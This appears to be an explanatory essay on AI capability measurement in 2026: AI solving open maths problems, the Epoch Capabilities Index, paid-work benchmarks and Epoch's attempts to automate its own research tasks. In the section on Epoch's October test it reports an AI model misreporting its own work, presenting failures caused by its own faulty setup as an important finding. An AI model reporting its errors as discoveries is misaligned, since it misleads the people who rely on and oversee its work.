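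The first success came in March 2026, when two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs that Epoch had graded "Moderately Interesting". According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, three other setups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, could also solve it at least some of the time. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem, judging in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. That may well be right, but Litt had warned on the Epoch AI podcast in January that once a model has found a proof, it is easy to look at it and decide that the problem was never very hard.

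Credit is also hard to divide between people and AI. Epoch at first listed one problem, about a symmetry group called M23, as solved by humans, because an author of the solution said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results that people probably could not have reached without AI but that AI did not reach alone. The same difficulty applies to the most famous result of the year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models.

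Tests under fixed conditions gave much lower success rates than the headlines might suggest. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others none. A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 4,000 problems were attempted and 63% of the 372 were solved in full, or roughly 6% of all those attempted. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI did not use thousands of agents on each problem.

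### Whether AI has had new ideas

Solving an open problem is a new ability, but it doesn't necessarily take a new idea. In January 2026, Litt thought models had not solved anything that required creativity, and he compared the open problems they had solved to low- or mid-level olympiad questions. By August the results were far stronger, but Burnham's view of their originality had changed less. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), he wrote that, as he understood mathematicians' assessments, all of AI's insights so far were of a kind that people regularly come up with.

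The best evidence at that point was OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture and so had tried to prove it. The AI found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argues that experts in algebraic number theory would probably have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but had no reason to. It adds that choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity.

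The October results make Burnham's August assessment look too low. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was more specific. He recognised a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative".

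Epoch sets a stricter standard for a further step. In July it noted that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that building new theory from nothing to solve a problem would be a significant advance. Sauer's two examples don't meet that standard, because the central trick was his. But very little human mathematics meets it either, and Litt doubts there is a sharp line between applying known techniques and inventing new ones. On the podcast he suggested that a new technique is arguably just a hundred existing things put together, and that the models might largely have lacked the months a person spends thinking about a problem.

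## Whether benchmarks measure one general ability, and how it relates to real work

Models that do better on FrontierMath usually also do better at repairing software and operating a computer. The pattern is so regular that Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a single underlying ability drives all the results, the ECI measures that ability. But scores could also rise together because developers work on all these skills at once.

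### How the index works

Benchmarks saturate, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The ECI compares them through other models whose tests overlap. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, Epoch can estimate how A compares with C.

To do this, Epoch assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

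Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model three units above it 95%. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores.

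The score's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and a highly specialised model may score low even if it excels in its field. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

### What is left after general ability

The ECI gives each model a single capability number, so it can't show whether there are further dimensions. In the "Claudiness" post of late 2025, Epoch AI looked for them with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. It then finds a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first and explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Suppose four models take a coding test and a maths test:

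| Model | Coding | Maths | Average | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 15% | 20% | +10 |
| B | 35% | 45% | 40% | −10 |
| C | 55% | 65% | 60% | −10 |
| D | 85% | 75% | 80% | +10 |

The first component gives both tests the same positive weight, so it ranks the models by their average. It accounts for 95% of the variance. The second component is the difference between coding and maths, and accounts for the other 5%. A and D are far apart on the first component but identical on the second, because both are better at coding than at maths by the same amount.

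Epoch used the data behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across reasoning settings. Epoch applied a logit transform, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and then estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight.

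Estimating a model's missing scores from those of similar models can exaggerate patterns already in the data. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, its estimated scores will resemble theirs, and the family will look more uniform than it would with real scores.

The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. Among the 12 benchmarks with most of the weight, they ranged from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch still calls the data well approximated by a single dimension. When it compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, only the first was clearly larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise, though some may reflect real abilities that are too small to detect with so few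 models.

The second component had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, all of which require a model to take many steps with tools. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The post's author interpreted this as a mix of agentic skill and weak vision, and possibly weak maths, but a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, including Opus 4 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, so the component may reflect the traits of OpenAI's models as much as those of Anthropic's.

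### One ability or many

Epoch AI offered two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

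AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Correlated scores can't show which explanation is right, because either one would produce them. In the example above, a developer might get from model B to model C by finding a better general training method, or by buying coding data and maths data separately. Both scores rise by 20 points either way.

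The Claude component is slightly easier to explain in a contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. If there were only one ability, that work should have improved maths just as much. The post called this only a bit of evidence, which seems right, because a strong general ability could exist alongside smaller specialised ones, as many psychologists believe it does in people. The post suggested that developers' spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if training in one field also helped in others.

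Later data confirmed part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used two specialised versions of the ECI, one calculated only from software benchmarks and the other only from maths benchmarks. A maths ECI of 160 means a model does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Most generations of Claude had a software score above their general score and a maths score below it, but the maths gap shrank to no more than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra had a higher general score than Claude Fable 5.1 and a record 170 in maths, but Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software, by 167 to 164.

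Claude's weakness in maths was therefore temporary, and Fable 5 even led on the corrected version of FrontierMath. The scores alone can't show whether Anthropic invested more in maths or its models' general ability caught up.

As a more direct test, the post proposed finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and seeing whether scores on it rise with general capability. If they do, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make generalisation look worse than it is.

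Epoch AI published Burnham's restatement of the question in August 2026, along with some evidence of this kind. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has not named and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large programs, they also did nearly as well in less common programming languages as in common ones. Burnham concluded that their reasoning was already quite flexible, but he was less sure how well they generalise to tasks further from their training, especially where success is harder to check. He also suggested that the common factor might be how much text a model can reason over without losing coherence.

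The answer affects forecasts. In a contingent world, AI can keep improving on almost every test, but only while developers can afford the data and computing power for each gain. In a deep world, some gains require no additional data or computing power.

### Ranking models and measuring the gaps

Even if there is one general ability, a scale can put models in the right order without measuring the distances between them. The Mohs hardness scale, for example, ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but the step from corundum at 9 to diamond at 10 is far larger in absolute hardness than the step from 8 to 9.

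The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumed logistic curve. Stretching the top half of the capability scale to twice its length, and redrawing every benchmark's curve to match, would leave the predicted scores and the ranking of models unchanged, but recent progress would look twice as fast. Epoch rules this out by assuming that all the curves have the same basic shape, which is a reasonable convention, though the scores don't prove that they do.

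The choice of benchmarks may also distort the distances between scores on the index. People design new tests to tell current models apart, and many recent ones involve the long chains of reasoning that newer models are good at. This could make the index rise faster even if broader ability grew at a steady rate.

The objection matters most for claims that AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI reports that the ECI has risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 scores above even this faster trend. The evidence that Fable 5.2 is better than its predecessors is much stronger than the evidence that progress has sped up.

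Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a 20-point gain would mean tasks 16 times as long. The same progress would therefore look linear in ECI points and exponential in time horizon, and neither measure shows which shape is the true one.

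That warning answers part of the objection, but there is no independent measure of "impressive" to test the rest. The new statistical method Epoch adopted in November doesn't provide one either, but it gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and probabilities, such as a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Such probabilities concern the order of models, so they remain useful even if the distances between scores are partly a convention. In his August post, Burnham suggested a possible solution, which was to link a point of ECI to something outside the tests, such as revenue.

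### Three tests of paid work

Some benchmarks start from work that people already pay for. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three that cover digital work other than coding: the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, APEX-Agents from Mercor, and GDPval from OpenAI.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Freelancers' real projects | Professionals in banking, consulting and law wrote them | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them |
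| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with the freelancer's | An AI model checks it against a list of facts | Experts compare the output with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

One RLI project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. In an APEX-Agents task, the AI model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European privacy law defines it, using documents in a file system that also holds another client's files. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker.

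On GDPval, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%, for a total of 74%. The RLI score also counts outputs at least as good as a person's, so the difference between 74% and 4% is mostly due to the tasks. RLI projects take longer, and most require images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text.

The software available to the models may also have held them back. One RLI scaffold runs on Linux and can't run Photoshop, so models have to use a less capable substitute. The first RLI evaluations also had a one-hour limit. The developers later extended it considerably and installed more software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. In APEX-Agents, models have to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard Python tools that the models probably already know how to use.

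Brand and Burnham thought the tasks were tidier than most jobs. The model gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of outputs, with no chance to ask what the client wants or revise the work after feedback. Only APEX-Agents includes a clutter of irrelevant files. Web access is another problem in GDPval, where about 5% of tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

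They concluded that near-perfect scores would show that people could delegate such tasks to AI, not that AI could take over whole jobs. Workers would spend less time producing documents and designs, and more time planning, assigning and checking work, much as programmers already do with coding agents. That is still a large change, and it may come quickly. By September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents, up from 30%, though Mercor had revised the benchmark by then, which may account for part of the rise.

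### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has also tried handing its own work to AI. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the idea of choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically checking how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried this on his own tasks in February 2026, such as writing a publishable article about a dataset. The AI failed them all, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

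*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger version in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. According to Epoch AI, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would apply to a person's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

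Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. This does not mean AI can do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to follow.

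The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the requirements were clear, than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch had also dropped the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to track what AI still can't do, but doing so lowers the average and helps explain why no task in the test was fit to automate.

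In November, Hong tested six models on real Epoch tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores. A pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of progress, since a model that meets 90% of the requirements fails just as one that meets 50% does. But employers face a similar threshold, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is nearly right. Hong, Burnham and Bye offered this as one reason AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores.

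The October test had 11 tasks, all from one research institute, so it provides little evidence about other workplaces. But it supports Brand and Burnham's distinction between delegating tasks and automating jobs. A flawed first draft can save time if an expert corrects it, but a model that reports its own error as a discovery can't do the whole job unsupervised.

### What to give up in the next tests

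In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argued that the familiar design for reasoning tests was obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that human experts can finish within several hours, and that those experts do better than AI. He recommended giving up at least one of these features, and accepted that the resulting tests would take more time and money.

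Benchmarks can fairly easily go beyond text. At a staff retreat, Epoch employees laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, then asked AI systems in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best system got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that a person could complete the task in well under half an hour.

For longer tasks, Burnham was interested in having models play a game many times, because that is how people get good at games. Epoch AI has since tried this with a campaign-style board game and found that models played reasonably well at first but barely improved with practice. Long tasks can also saturate quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that the best models, which had struggled to beat the card-based video game Slay the Spire six months earlier, were winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won only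 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players, so that version can still measure progress.

For outputs that are hard to grade, Burnham suggested relying on people who already judge such work. The official olympiad markers graded the AI proofs in 2025, and a model could also enter a short-story contest or submit an article to a law review. Epoch's test on its own work is of this type. These judgements are closer to what matters in a job, but they take a long time, so such tests tend to be small and a difference of a few points between two models means little.

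The last option is to set tasks that go beyond what human experts can do. Epoch's collection of unsolved maths problems is one example. Another is AlgoTune, which measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs. Matching the best human-written program doesn't saturate a test like that, because the program can often be made faster still.

Burnham did not want tests of whole jobs to replace reasoning tests, because failure at a job doesn't by itself show why the model failed. In GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment, for example, the model may have been bad at estimating how much text the other models needed, or it may have failed to check its own setup when so many runs came back empty. A narrower test of each skill could help tell these explanations apart.
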